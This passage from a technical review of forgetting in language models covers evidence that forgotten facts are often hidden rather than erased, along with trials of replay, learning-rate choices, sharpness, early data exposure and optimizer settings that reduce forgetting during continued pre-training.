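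Copies that had once learned a fact needed about 0.7 fewer updates to relearn it than the controls. A fact that the model had never seen took about four updates, so this was a reduction of roughly 18%. Copies that had first learned a wrong answer had no advantage over the controls, so practice at answering the question probably doesn't explain the reduction, although the wrong answer may itself have slowed relearning.

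The forgetting was only partial, since the copies that had learned a fact still favoured the right answer more than the controls did. Zhou tried to remove that difference with harsher training, but this damaged the model so badly that its perplexity reached about 1,900. The experiment therefore shows that past learning leaves a trace beyond what can be measured from the model's answers, but it doesn't show that this is true of a completely forgotten fact.

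### Retraining on other old facts

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "spurious forgetting" in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They trained a model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then on questions and answers about people from that group, and finally on questions and answers about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 steps of the final stage.

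One experiment checked whether the facts were still there by taking checkpoints from throughout training, training each for one epoch on half of the old questions, and testing it on the other half. Accuracy recovered to nearly 100% for checkpoints from the first 150 steps and to 96% for the final checkpoint, after 62,500 steps on the new people. Without this retraining, the final checkpoint answered only 11% of the old questions correctly.

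The retraining used a large number of old questions. There were six for each of at least 50,000 people, and half of them were used, which is at least 150,000. But the invented attributes were random, so these questions could hardly have revealed the answers to the rest. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that most of the facts were hidden rather than erased.

Zheng and colleagues define spurious forgetting formally as a rise in the loss on old facts that training on different facts can completely reverse. The final checkpoint does not quite meet this definition.

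They attribute the collapse to a loss of "task alignment", the ability to apply stored knowledge to a task. Their analysis of the weights supports this. The first 150 steps on the new people changed the weights along nearly the same directions as the earlier training on questions had, as if undoing it. Later steps moved the weights in quite different directions, especially in the lowest layers.

Zheng and colleagues then froze the lowest layers during the last stage, which raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to as much as 44%. EWC, LAMOL and two other methods reached at most 23% when the model also learned more than 99% of the new answers. Replaying a fifth of the old data reached 77%, so freezing left many hidden facts inaccessible.

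The model was answering questions in the same format about the new people, so task alignment must involve more than knowing how to answer a question. Something more specific must have blocked its answers about the earlier people.

### A memory that hides its facts

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues worked out how this can happen in one setting. They randomly split the possible answers for each attribute into two halves. Old people in group A have answers from one half, and those in group B have answers from the other. The new people have answers only from B's half. If Ana Brel belongs to group A, her half of the cities might include Lyon and Turin, while the new people come from Porto, Ghent and other cities in B's half.

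When Palit and colleagues trained a small transformer on the new people alone, its recall of group A collapsed before the model had learned most of the new facts. Recall then partly recovered, although no one from group A appeared in training again, and finally eroded slowly. The collapse barely affected recall of group B. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of both groups fell slowly and steadily.

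To explain this, they built a memory much like the matrix memory described earlier, but with two matrices and a normalization layer between them. Each fact has a key of the form

k = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · e

The direction μ is the same for all facts and represents what similar questions have in common, such as the words "was born in". Each fact also has its own random direction e. Random directions in 128 dimensions are nearly at right angles, so any two keys overlap by about α, which is 0.5 in the main experiment. The first matrix turns a key into a hidden state h. The normalization layer rescales every hidden state to the same length, and the second matrix turns the result into scores for 32 possible answers, 16 in each half. Groups A and B and the new group each have 128 facts.

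A training step on a new fact also moves the hidden state of every old fact whose key overlaps with the new one. Since all keys overlap by about α, every old hidden state moves in nearly the same way:

dh/dt ≈ −α · δ

Here δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state, averaged over the new facts. The model at first spreads its guesses about new people over both halves, but all the right answers are in one half, so every correction includes a push towards that half. If the corrections were unrelated, the average would be close to zero. The facts about the ten people from Porto harmed Ana's answer in the matrix memory in the same way.

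This common shift hides the old facts while largely preserving the differences between them. Ana's hidden state still gives Lyon a higher score than Turin, but the cities in the new people's half now score higher than either. When recall was lowest, the memory recalled only 17% of group A's facts, but for 93% of the group's facts it still ranked the right answer first among the 16 answers in that answer's half.

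The collapse comes early because the common shift is fast. The part of the correction that all new facts share moves every hidden state with weight α = 0.5. A new fact's own correction moves its hidden state with weight 1/128, which is 64 times smaller.

### Why the facts come back

Normalization makes the collapse temporary. It fixes the length of the hidden state, so when the shared part grows, the individual part that identifies the answer shrinks. Suppose the individual part has length 1 and the shared part, at right angles to it, grows to 1.1. The total length is then about 1.5, so rescaling shrinks the individual part by a third. Palit and colleagues measured about that reduction at the lowest point of the collapse.

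At first, this shrinking lowers the loss on the new facts, because their individual parts point strongly to wrong answers. Once the memory has learned the new facts, those parts point to the right answers, and the shift interferes. Further training on the new facts therefore reduces the shift, which also uncovers the old facts.

Under the simplifying assumption that all new facts have hidden states of the same shape, the length s of the common shift changes at the rate

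ds/dt = α√d · σ(σ·γ_shared − s·γ_individual) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

d is the number of dimensions and σ is the length of the individual part. The margin γ_shared measures how much the shared direction favours the right answers to the new facts over the memory's current predictions, and γ_individual measures the same for the individual parts.

Only the bracket in the numerator can change the sign. For example, with σ = 1 and s = 2, γ_shared might be 0.5 and γ_individual −0.3 early in training. The bracket is then 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, and the shift grows. Later, the predictions for the new people have all moved to the correct half, so the shared direction can't improve them much further. If γ_shared is now 0.02 and γ_individual is 0.3, the bracket is 0.02 − 0.6 = −0.58, and the shift shrinks. Without the simplifying assumption, the equation matched the measured shift to within 1% of its range.

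Without normalization, the equation reduces to ds/dt = α·γ_shared. Nothing in it can reverse the shift, so the old facts stay hidden. Palit and colleagues also removed the other ingredients one at a time:

| Change to the memory | Recall of group A |
|---|---|
| None | Falls to 17%, returns to about 55%, then erodes |
| Less overlap between keys | Declines gradually, with no recovery |
| New answers from both halves | Declines gradually |
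| No normalization | Collapses and stays low |

When the new answers came from both halves, the old hidden states still moved together nearly as far, but the push towards the wrong half was only a tenth as large. The movement therefore does harm only if it favours particular answers.

The recovery is incomplete partly because the force that reverses the shift fades as the errors on the new facts disappear. The second matrix also stores some of the bias towards the new answers, and nothing reverses that part. When Palit and colleagues froze this matrix, the recovered accuracy rose from 56% to 61%. The rest of the loss comes from changes specific to each old fact.

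Replay affects these two kinds of loss differently. Replaying 16 of the 128 old facts raised the lowest accuracy on the other 112 from 17% to 50%, because it counteracted the common shift. It raised final accuracy on those 112 only from 54% to 62%. A test early in training would therefore exaggerate how much replaying a few facts protects the rest.

### Removing the shift from transformers

The small transformer with the two groups of people has eight layers and, in its main version, no feed-forward layers. At the lowest point of the collapse, it recalled only 12% of group A's facts, but it still ranked the right answer first within its half for 86% of them. Palit and colleagues averaged the change in the model's output scores over all of group A's facts about the same attribute, then subtracted that average from each fact's scores. This removed the collapse and left only a slow decline.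 The subtraction is the same for every fact about an attribute, so it can't supply Ana's birthplace in particular.

The timing also fits the explanation. Changing the learning rate and batch size moved the bottom of the collapse to anywhere between steps 34 and 100, but the model always recalled 36% to 44% of the new facts at that point. With 125 new people instead of 500, the bottom came when the model already recalled 89% of the new facts. The equation explains both results, because the shift reverses when the individual parts start to favour the right answers, not at a fixed step or level of accuracy. A higher learning rate also made the collapse deeper, which the equation doesn't predict.

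A version with feed-forward layers behaved similarly but collapsed less. Its recall of group A fell to 53%, recovered to 93% and then declined to 75%. Subtracting the common change raised the lowest point to 99%.

Palit and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 1B on real facts that had not been arranged into halves. They tracked 422 facts, 87% of which the model recalled at the start, and fine-tuned it on new facts whose answers began with different tokens. One set paired invented people with random employers, cities, nationalities and languages. The other paired real products with their manufacturers.

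They could not average the scores in the same way because the questions about the old facts took many forms, so they edited the weights instead. For each matrix in the model's transformer layers, they calculated the total change since the start of fine-tuning and removed its single strongest direction. This direction accounted for only about 15% of the squared size of a typical change.

| New facts | Step | Old facts, as trained | Old facts, direction removed | New facts, as trained | New facts, direction removed |
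|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect on the old facts. The edit also lowered recall of the new product facts, so it might have just returned the model to an earlier point in fine-tuning. Palit and colleagues ruled this out by comparing models with equal recall of the new facts. When that recall was 34%, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts, compared with 73% for the unedited model earlier in fine-tuning.

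Recall of the old facts began to return during fine-tuning when the new facts were about invented people, though it was still only 38% at step 400. It never returned when the new facts were about real products. A plausible explanation is that the type of product gives a clue to the manufacturer, since a car probably comes from a carmaker, so the shared direction stays useful and training doesn't undo the shift. However, the two sets of new facts also differ in other ways.

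Fine-tuning can also uncover hidden facts, though this effect was smaller in this experiment. Recall of the old facts rose from 87% to about 93% in the first 25 to 30 steps, even though none of them appeared in training. For every fact that became correct, the model had already ranked the right answer above the other possible answers, but below some continuation that wasn't an answer.

This mechanism doesn't fully explain the collapse that Zheng and colleagues observed. Their new people's answers came from the same lists as the old people's, and in Palit and colleagues' experiments, new answers from both halves produced only gradual forgetting. Palit and colleagues suggest that the common shift they found may be one form of lost task alignment, so there may be other forms.

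### Recovery in a repeating cycle

An earlier experiment found a different kind of recovery without replay. In *Reawakening knowledge* (2024), Yang, Jones and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-1B on 100 news articles in a fixed order, taking ten training steps on each article before moving to the next. They repeated the cycle five times.

In the second cycle, the loss on the first article rose until about the 60th article and then started to fall. By the time the first article returned, the model had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten. With the articles shuffled in each epoch, the loss kept rising until the article returned. The recovery was stronger in larger models and much weaker in one with 160 million parameters.

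The last articles in the cycle contained nothing about the first, so the recovered information must have been in the weights. Yang and colleagues think that neighbouring articles develop similar representations over repeated cycles, so training on one also helps with the next. Consistent with this, when they reversed part of the order, training on an article helped nearly as much with the one that used to come before it as with the one that used to follow it.

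This recovery depends on a regular cycle, which ordinary pre-training doesn't have. The experiment also measured the loss on whole articles, so it doesn't show that the model could answer questions about them again.

### Passages that return during pre-training

In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden text in ordinary pre-training runs. They followed passages that Pythia-1B and the 7-billion-parameter model Amber had apparently trained on only once. They gave each model the first 32 tokens of a passage and counted the edits needed to turn its continuation into the real one.

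After the first checkpoint, the number of edits fluctuated without a trend, and some passages that the model couldn't continue at one checkpoint returned nearly complete at a later one. Leybzon and Kervadec had seen similar fluctuations in OLMo. Duan and colleagues also tested the weights by adding a small amount of random noise to every weight, repeating this 200 times and keeping the best continuation. With noise, the model at step 10,000 reproduced passages that it did not reproduce without noise until up to 10,000 steps later. The noise did not recover passages that the model never memorized or had not yet trained on.

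Adding random noise to the model recovered these passages. Random noise contains no information about a passage, so the model still stored them in a form that was easy to recover. Sampling 200 continuations from the unchanged model didn't recover them, so the noise did more than provide extra attempts.

The model may not have learned the passages from a single exposure. Duan and colleagues removed passages that shared 30 or more tokens in a row with other training text, but looser variants could have remained. Their published examples include an automatic chat-room message and a website disclaimer, which probably both exist in many versions. The results are the best evidence for hidden memories in ordinary pre-training, but they concern exact wording rather than facts.

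### Traces of when training happened

Researchers can also train a probe, a simple classifier, on a model's internal activations. In *Fresh in Memory* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger used probes to test whether activations reveal when a model trained on something. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B in six stages on questions about 16,000 famous people, with a different group of people in each stage. They replaced every name with a random string so the model could not use what it already knew about the people.

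The researchers then asked the model a question that had not appeared in training, such as what a string meant, and recorded the activations. A probe distinguished people in the first training stage from those in the last with about 90% accuracy, even for people not used to train the probe. It was less accurate for neighbouring stages. When the researchers trained the model on one stage's data again, the average activation for that group moved to the most recent position.

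The trace persisted after 30 more epochs on a shuffled mix of all six groups, when a newly trained probe still reached about 63% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. But when the stages contained different questions about the same people, the probe identified a question's stage only about 60% of the time, and this weaker trace disappeared after mixed training.

The experiment also shows how easily a test can miss information. The activations for people from the first stage eventually looked the same along one direction as those for people the model had never trained on, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues could still separate the two groups along another direction.

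These probes detect when a model was trained on a name and, to some extent, how much, but not whether it still stores facts about that person. A model could still distinguish "Ana Brel" from names it was never trained on after losing her birthplace. To test for the fact itself, a probe trained only on other people would have to predict her birthplace from the model's activations.

### Evidence that some loss is permanent

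Not all forgotten facts are merely hidden. In Palit and colleagues' memory, removing the shared part of the weight change restored recall of group A to 100% at the lowest point of the collapse, but only to 91% after about 1,000 steps. The changes specific to each fact keep accumulating because nothing in the equations reverses them. When the memory got an old fact wrong, it gave the answer for the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as the answer for a randomly chosen new fact. The matrix memory predicts this kind of interference.

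Preventing the collapse did not stop this gradual loss. In one experiment, Palit and colleagues blocked the shared direction throughout training on the new facts. Recall of group A never collapsed, but after 5,000 steps it was 45%, slightly lower than the 51% without blocking.

Recall in the small transformer without feed-forward layers fell to 29% after 1,200 steps, and removing the strongest direction from each weight change raised it only to 37%. The other 63% of the facts may not have been erased. By then, the strongest direction was largely unrelated to the common shift, so the edit could have missed facts that another method would recover. Researchers working on continued pre-training have also reported a drift in output embeddings that later editing could not repair.

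The strongest argument for permanent loss is that a model's weights can hold only a limited amount of information, and hidden facts take up space too. This argument doesn't apply to most of the experiments here, because their models were probably far below that limit.

Most of the evidence for hidden facts also comes from fine-tuning with little later training. A rough comparison uses the sum of the learning rate over all later steps, which predicted forgetting in Xu and colleagues' search model:

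| Later training | Sum of the learning rate |
|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B, 400 steps on new facts | about 0.0035 |
| Zheng and colleagues' model, 62,500 steps on new people | about 0.3 |
| One year of web text at the peak rate in Fabre and colleagues' ordered run | 75 |

The models and data differ too much for these calculations to predict how much each model would forget. But the calculations do show that a 96% recovery rate after Zheng and colleagues' fine-tuning is little evidence about facts that a model was last trained on before several years of web text.

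Ordinary pre-training also mixes many kinds of answers in each shuffled batch of web text, so the pushes that cause a common shift should mostly cancel out. If Palit and colleagues' mechanism applies to pre-training, forgetting should be mainly the gradual kind, which training doesn't reverse. They expect recovery driven by normalization to be weaker on real data.

Chronological training could produce more of a common shift if the text of a new period concentrates on new names and topics. Researchers could look for such a shift in the ordered web model by fine-tuning its last checkpoint on half of the KairosQA questions about 2018 and testing it on the other half, with unrelated facts in the two halves. They would also need to fine-tune a control model in the same way on questions about another year, to separate recovered facts from general practice with the test. If accuracy on the untouched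 questions rose to the level of the 2018 checkpoint, most of the lost facts would have been hidden rather than erased.

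## Trials of ways to reduce forgetting in continued pre-training

Developers who update a model would rather prevent forgetting than recover facts afterwards. They can repeat some old text during training, limit how much the weights change, prepare the model during pre-training, or adjust how the optimizer treats particular weights. Each approach also tests an explanation of forgetting. For example, if repeating a little old text prevents most of the forgetting, the model must have had room for both the old material and the new.

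### Replay as a second loss

Marek and colleagues add replay to the training objective as an extra term:

total loss = loss on new text + λ × loss on replayed text

The number λ sets how strongly training protects the old predictions. Mixing old text into the training data has much the same effect. As *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) notes, if a share p of the text is old, the average loss is (1 − p) times the loss on new text plus p times the loss on old text. A 5% share therefore corresponds to a λ of about 0.05, and an even mix to a λ of 1.

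Marek and colleagues tried two kinds of replay loss. One is ordinary next-token prediction on the old text. The other is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from those of a frozen copy of the old model. If the frozen copy gives Lyon 50% and Paris 5% after "Ana Brel was born in", the KL divergence is zero only when the new model gives these and all other next tokens the same probabilities as the frozen copy. Next-token prediction instead raises the probability of whichever city comes next in the replayed text.

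The old model can write the replayed text, so the original training data isn't needed. Marek and colleagues prompted the old model with only the marker that opens a document in pre-training. Even Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model already tuned as an assistant, produced text that resembled web pages, research papers and computer code. STOC instead prompts the old model with snippets of the new text.

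Self-generated replay completely prevented forgetting in the two-million-parameter model that learned addition, sorting and other simple tasks in turn. In a more realistic test, Marek and colleagues trained a model with 205 million parameters on 30 billion tokens of general text, then on 10 million tokens of mathematics. The KL penalty with a λ of 10 led to the least forgetting, whether the replayed text was real or self-generated. Next-token prediction did almost as well. With LoRA, the model learned less mathematics than with ordinary training and forgot more, so training fewer weights does not in itself protect the old material. The failure of O-LoRA in O'Neill's experiments supports this conclusion.

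A λ of 10 gives the replayed text ten times the weight of the new text, far more than a 5% mix does. The model can still learn from the new text because the KL penalty and its gradient start at zero and grow only as the model's predictions on the replayed text change.

The choice of loss mattered more when the replayed text came from another source. Marek and colleagues trained the Llama model on Verilog, a language for designing chips, and measured forgetting with three tests of science and general knowledge. The KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting with both self-generated text and text from OLMo 3's training data. Next-token prediction on the OLMo text caused more forgetting than no replay, probably because the model had to learn a second unfamiliar body of text.

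A penalty on every change can also hinder updates to outdated facts. If the replayed text mentions Ana Brel's old employer, the penalty helps preserve that answer. Marek and colleagues didn't test such updates.

### When there is no room for both

Marek and colleagues tested the role of capacity by comparing two models with 6 million parameters. One had trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio when developers want the best model for a given amount of training compute. The other had trained on 100 billion tokens, or about 17,000 per parameter. They then trained both on Spanish, with a KL penalty on self-generated text.

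The first model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily trained one could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English, with λ determining the balance. In a wider set of runs, every model reached a target loss on Spanish under a weak penalty, but forgetting was severe. A strong penalty reduced the forgetting, but the smallest and most heavily trained models failed to reach the target within 100 epochs.

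This would be expected if capacity were the limit, since replay can't free up capacity in a full model. But the evidence is indirect, because Marek and colleagues used model size and pre-training loss as stand-ins for free capacity. Long pre-training can also make a model easier to disturb for reasons unrelated to capacity.

The limit is most relevant to small models. Marek and colleagues note that developers train some of them on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter to make them cheaper to run. Fabre and colleagues trained their 6-billion-parameter models on only about 400 tokens per parameter. When Marek and colleagues compared models with the same pre-training loss, the larger ones forgot less, but adding replay reduced forgetting much more than increasing model size did.

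### Replay in large updates

Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) described an earlier recipe in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*. It raises the learning rate again at the start of the update, then lowers it gradually. It also replaces part of the new text with old text, so the total amount of training stays the same.

Ibrahim and colleagues trained a model with 405 million parameters on the Pile, then on hundreds of billions of tokens of either SlimPajama, which is also mostly English, or German text. Replayed Pile data made up 5% of the tokens in the second stage for SlimPajama and 25% for German. The updated models matched models trained from scratch on the old and new data combined, in both final loss and average benchmark scores. A 10-billion-parameter model updated on SlimPajama also matched one trained from scratch.

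In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a developer updates a model every month for years, which two large updates don't show. They used 114 monthly Common Crawl snapshots from May 2013 to July 2024. They first trained 3-billion-parameter models on 110 billion tokens from the first month. In the longer runs, they then trained on another 330 billion tokens, divided equally among the other 113 months.

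One replay schedule gave every month seen so far an equal share of each update, so by the hundredth month only 1% of the text was new. Another always gave half of each update to the current month and divided the rest equally among the earlier ones. The table shows the loss minus that of a single model trained on all the months together, in nats per token, so a negative number means a lower loss than that model's.

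| Training method | Earlier months | Current month |
|---|---|---|
| No replay | 0.082 | −0.011 |
| No replay, peak learning rate lowered over the months | 0.058 | −0.002 |
| EWC | 0.055 | 0.011 |
| Half replay | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Half replay, peak learning rate lowered over the months | −0.002 | 0.016 |
| Equal share for every month | 0.001 | 0.044 |
| New model from scratch about every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 |

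Without replay, perplexity on earlier months was about 8.5% higher than the comparison model's. Replay removed nearly all of this gap, while EWC and lower learning rates removed about a third. Half replay with falling learning rates did about as well on earlier months as repeatedly training from scratch and used 2.6 times less computation. It did better on the current month because the models trained from scratch were often out of date.

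A small share of replay gave much of the benefit. In shorter runs, with 110 billion tokens after the first month, 10% replay reduced the gap on earlier months from 0.072 to 0.039 and raised the loss on the current month by only 0.002. With 50% replay, the gap fell to 0.024, but the current month's loss rose by 0.015. Increasing replay to 90% improved results on earlier months by only another 0.002.

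The best share of replayed text also depended on the subject. Replay improved predictions of mathematics answers and of the documentation for NumPy, a programming library dating from 1995. It worsened predictions of the documentation for PyTorch, released in 2016, because much of the replayed text predated the library. Developers who care about a fast-changing field therefore can't choose a replay share from average loss alone.

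The trial by Li and colleagues also came closer than the others to testing facts. They took Wikipedia passages that stayed the same from one snapshot to the next and measured the model's loss only on proper nouns. In the longer runs, the gap on earlier passages was 0.026 without replay and 0.017 with half replay. Lowering the peak learning rate over the months, without replay, reduced the gap to 0.010, so the learning rate mattered more than replay here. The models often did best on a passage years after training on the web snapshot from the same date. Li and colleagues think later pages may have taught the models the same facts, which would also explain why replay mattered less.

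### What replay can do for a rare fact

Suppose a fact appears once in every 10 billion tokens of the old training data. A developer updates the model on a billion tokens, 5% of which are a random sample of that data. The update replays 50 million tokens, which contain the fact 0.005 times on average:

50,000,000 / 10,000,000,000 = 0.005

The fact therefore has a 99.5% chance of not appearing at all. The table shows how many times, on average, facts of different frequency appear in this update and in one that replays 10 billion tokens.

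| Frequency in the old data | 50 million replayed tokens | 10 billion replayed tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Once per million tokens | 50 | 10,000 |
| Once per 100 million tokens | 0.5 | 100 |
| Once per 10 billion tokens | 0.005 | 1 |

A small replay sample repeats common facts many times but leaves out the rarest ones, so any protection it gives those must come from something other than repetition. The same is true of text generated by the old model if facts appear in it about as often as they did in that model's training data.

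Replay might still protect a rare fact indirectly. To a first approximation, one training step changes the loss on an old fact by

−η × [(1 − p) × g_fact · g_new + p × g_fact · g_replay]

Here η is the learning rate, p is the share of replayed text, and each g is the gradient of the loss on the fact, the new text or the replayed text. The last term lowers the loss on the fact if the gradients for the fact and the replayed text point partly in the same direction. This could happen if an update makes all French cities less likely. Replayed text about people from Lyon and Paris would then make French cities more likely again, including Ana Brel's birthplace, even though no replayed sentence mentions her.

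The old model has already learned most of what the replayed text can teach it, so g_replay is small at first. It grows as training on the new text makes the model worse at predicting the replayed text. This may be why a small share of replay can prevent so much general damage. But it also suggests that replay can't correct damage that affects only the model's memory of Ana's birthplace, because that damage wouldn't make its predictions of the replayed text worse.

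*Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models* (2024) analyses a related method, mixing random or generic text into training instead of the old facts. It derives conditions under which a model trained with this mix has a lower loss on the old facts than one trained without it. In O'Neill's experiments, varied examples of later facts may have helped the model keep earlier facts for a similar reason, by limiting how much it changed overall.

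Replaying a few old facts can leave the others only partly protected. In Palit and colleagues' small memory model, it reduced the temporary collapse of the other facts much more than their lasting loss. If the same holds in language models, a small replay sample prevents forgetting that affects many facts at once but does much less to prevent damage to individual facts.

The released Hubble models would allow a direct test, because their developers inserted passages into the training data a known number of times. Researchers could continue training these models with and without replay, leaving the inserted passages out of the replayed text, and compare how well the models retain passages that had appeared once, 16 times or 256 times.

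### Learning rates before and during the update

Ibrahim and colleagues recommend raising the learning rate back to about its original peak at the start of an update. In Li and colleagues' monthly updates, this would have been harmful. Their initial training had a peak rate of 0.003, but the best peak for new text in the later months was 0.0001, thirty times lower. These are the results without replay in the shorter runs:

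| Peak learning rate in each monthly update | Earlier months | Current month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.197 | 0.083 |
| 0.0003 | 0.125 | 0.041 |
| 0.0001 | 0.072 | 0.027 |
| 0.00003 | 0.060 | 0.042 |

A peak learning rate of 0.001 was worse for both old and new text. Lowering the peak below 0.0001 reduced forgetting further, but the model learned less from the current month. Li and colleagues suspect that their recommendation differs from the earlier one because they made many small updates instead of one or two large ones.

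A lower learning rate could reduce forgetting just because the model learns less. To rule this out, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, compared models that had reached the same training loss. They fine-tuned four models, each with about a billion parameters, on conversations at a range of learning rates. At the same loss, models trained at higher rates scored lower on six tests of general ability.

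Rofin and colleagues explain this by noting that as a training step gets longer, the model's internal representations move away from the original ones at a steady rate, but each further increase in length reduces the loss by less. Suppose a short step lowers the loss by 1 unit and rotates the representations by 1 degree, and a step twice as long lowers the loss by 1.6 units and rotates them by 2 degrees. Lowering the loss by 8 units then takes eight short steps, which rotate the representations by 8 degrees in total, or five long steps, which rotate them by 10 degrees.

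Low learning rates require more training, but replay can reduce the amount needed. Marek and colleagues mixed English into the batches while teaching small models Spanish. This let them use a high learning rate and reach the target loss much sooner, without the heavy forgetting that such a rate otherwise causes.

The learning rate during pre-training has the opposite effect. Marek and colleagues pre-trained small models at different learning rates until they reached the same loss on English. The models pre-trained at higher rates forgot less English when they later learned Spanish.

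Rofin and colleagues connect this to sharpness, or how quickly the loss rises when the weights change. They estimated it by adding random noise to the weights and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. In SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 billion), sharpness stayed level while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply during annealing. When they fine-tuned SmolLM3 checkpoints from different points in pre-training, forgetting also increased suddenly from the point where annealing began.

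Optimization theory suggests a reason for the link between annealing and sharpness. In ordinary gradient descent, sharpness tends to rise until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Lowering the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0001 therefore raises this limit from 2,000 to 20,000. Language models use different optimizers, so the formula may not apply to them exactly. Rofin and colleagues also acknowledge that their evidence for the link is correlational.

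*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* describes a more direct test. Researchers gave a checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B a short extra phase of training with a method designed to reduce sharpness, which reduced forgetting by 31% when they later trained the model on mathematics. This supports sharpness as a cause of forgetting, though the extra phase could have changed the model in other ways.

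Annealing improves the finished model and helps it retain facts from the end of training, but it may make later updates more damaging. One solution is to keep a copy of the model from before annealing and start the next update from that copy. Ibrahim and colleagues cite DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, which did this when it trained a model on another 6 trillion tokens with 30% replay. The model became much better at writing code and kept most of its language ability.

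### Putting later data into pre-training

Developers sometimes know before pre-training what specialized data they will use later. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) tested whether including some of this data in pre-training helps a model retain it. In one experiment, they pre-trained models with 135 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens of web text, then trained them on music data until they stopped improving, and finally on chemistry. For some models, the pre-training text also included one copy of part or all of the music data. The largest music dataset had 300 million tokens, so music made up at most about 3% of the pre-training text.

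Right after the music stage, all the models had nearly the same loss on music. After the chemistry stage, the models that had seen more music during pre-training had kept more of what they learned about music.

The models with early exposure had also seen more music in total, so Feng and colleagues ran another comparison in which every model saw each piece of music data exactly once, either during pre-training or in the music stage. Moving more of it into pre-training raised the loss on music right after the music stage but lowered it after the chemistry stage. They conclude that it is best to put some of the music data in each of pre-training and the music stage. Early exposure also helped in 1-billion-parameter models and when instructions replaced music. *Mix Early, Forget Less* reports that mixing in a few percent of specialized data during pre-training makes models more resistant to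 forgetting.

Feng and colleagues propose an explanation based on a two-layer linear network. In a simplified version, the strength of one feature is the product of two weights, u and v. The gradient for u is proportional to v, and the gradient for v is proportional to u. If both are zero, neither can change, so the network can't start using a feature that pre-training left at zero. A network pre-trained without music therefore has to learn about it by altering features it also uses for other text, and later training on chemistry overwrites those features. Including even a little music in pre-training can create separate features that the chemistry training doesn't change.

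The proof assumes that later data never activates the music features and that unused features are exactly zero. In a real model, the separation would be less complete. In the matrix memory, this separation would correspond to giving the old facts keys that hardly overlap with the keys of later facts.

These results do not necessarily contradict the Hubble experiments, in which models lost text that appeared only in the first quarter of training. In Feng and colleagues' main comparison, the models that saw the material early also went through a full training stage on it.

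Early placement can't help with facts that don't exist yet, such as the winner of next year's election. It is more useful for a company that already has specialized documents and controls the model's pre-training. For recent facts that developers already know, Zhao and Zhu also changed the original training order with a mixed corpus, but they did so to make the model prefer current answers.

### Tokens missing from the new text

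*A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) traced part of the forgetting to the output embeddings. These are lists of numbers, one list for each token in the vocabulary, that a model uses to score which token should come next. When an English model trains on Korean, most English tokens are never the correct next token, so every training step slightly lowers their scores.

If h is the model's internal state and p(t) is the probability of a token t that is not the right answer, the gradient for that token's output embedding is p(t)h. This is tiny for most tokens. But Adam, a widely used optimizer, adjusts each step to the usual size of the gradient:

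step = η × m / (√v + ε)

Here m is a running average of the gradient, √v is its typical size, and ε is a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸. Suppose the gradient for one number in an absent token's embedding is always about 5 × 10⁻⁸, in the same direction. Both m and √v are then about 5 × 10⁻⁸, so Adam's step is 83% of the learning rate even though the gradient is tiny.

Han and colleagues raised ε to 10⁻⁴ for the output embeddings only. In the same example, this cuts the step to 0.05% of the learning rate. They tested the change on eight models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, training each on 40 million tokens of Korean. In seven of them, the change removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting, measured as the increase in loss on English text and computer code. The models learned Korean about as well as without the change. The smallest model forgot catastrophically at its best learning rate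 for Korean, and the change didn't help there, but at a lower learning rate it removed 73% of the forgetting.

Experiments with frozen weights support this explanation. In five models, freezing the output-embedding weights with the smallest gradients reduced forgetting by 31% to 51%. Freezing the corresponding weights in the input embeddings made almost no difference. An input embedding receives a gradient only when its token appears, so training on Korean mostly doesn't change the English ones.

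The change must take place during training. When Han and colleagues tried to undo the drift in the finished models, they recovered less than 5% of the loss. The rest of the change to the embeddings had partly compensated for the shared drift, so removing it afterwards didn't restore the old predictions. By contrast, Palit and colleagues recovered many facts in OLMo 2 1B by removing a shared change.

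Replay worked well alongside the new setting:

| Model | 1% replay alone | Higher ε alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 28% less forgetting | 70% less | 80% less |
| OLMo 2 1B | 38% less | 43% less | 74% less |

In the Qwen run, 1% replay is only about 400,000 tokens. A fact that appears once per 10 billion tokens would appear in that sample 0.00004 times on average. The 28% reduction is good evidence that replay can protect general language ability without repeating rare facts, but it doesn't show that the model kept those facts.

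The method depends on the new text lacking many of the old tokens. When Han and colleagues fine-tuned three models on English instructions, the higher ε removed only 6% to 15% of the forgetting. Even with Korean text, results for one model varied widely, and two of its six runs recovered little and learned less Korean. Absent tokens are probably a minor cause of forgetting in an English model updated with English news, because the news uses most of the common vocabulary.

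### Cost, access to old data and measures

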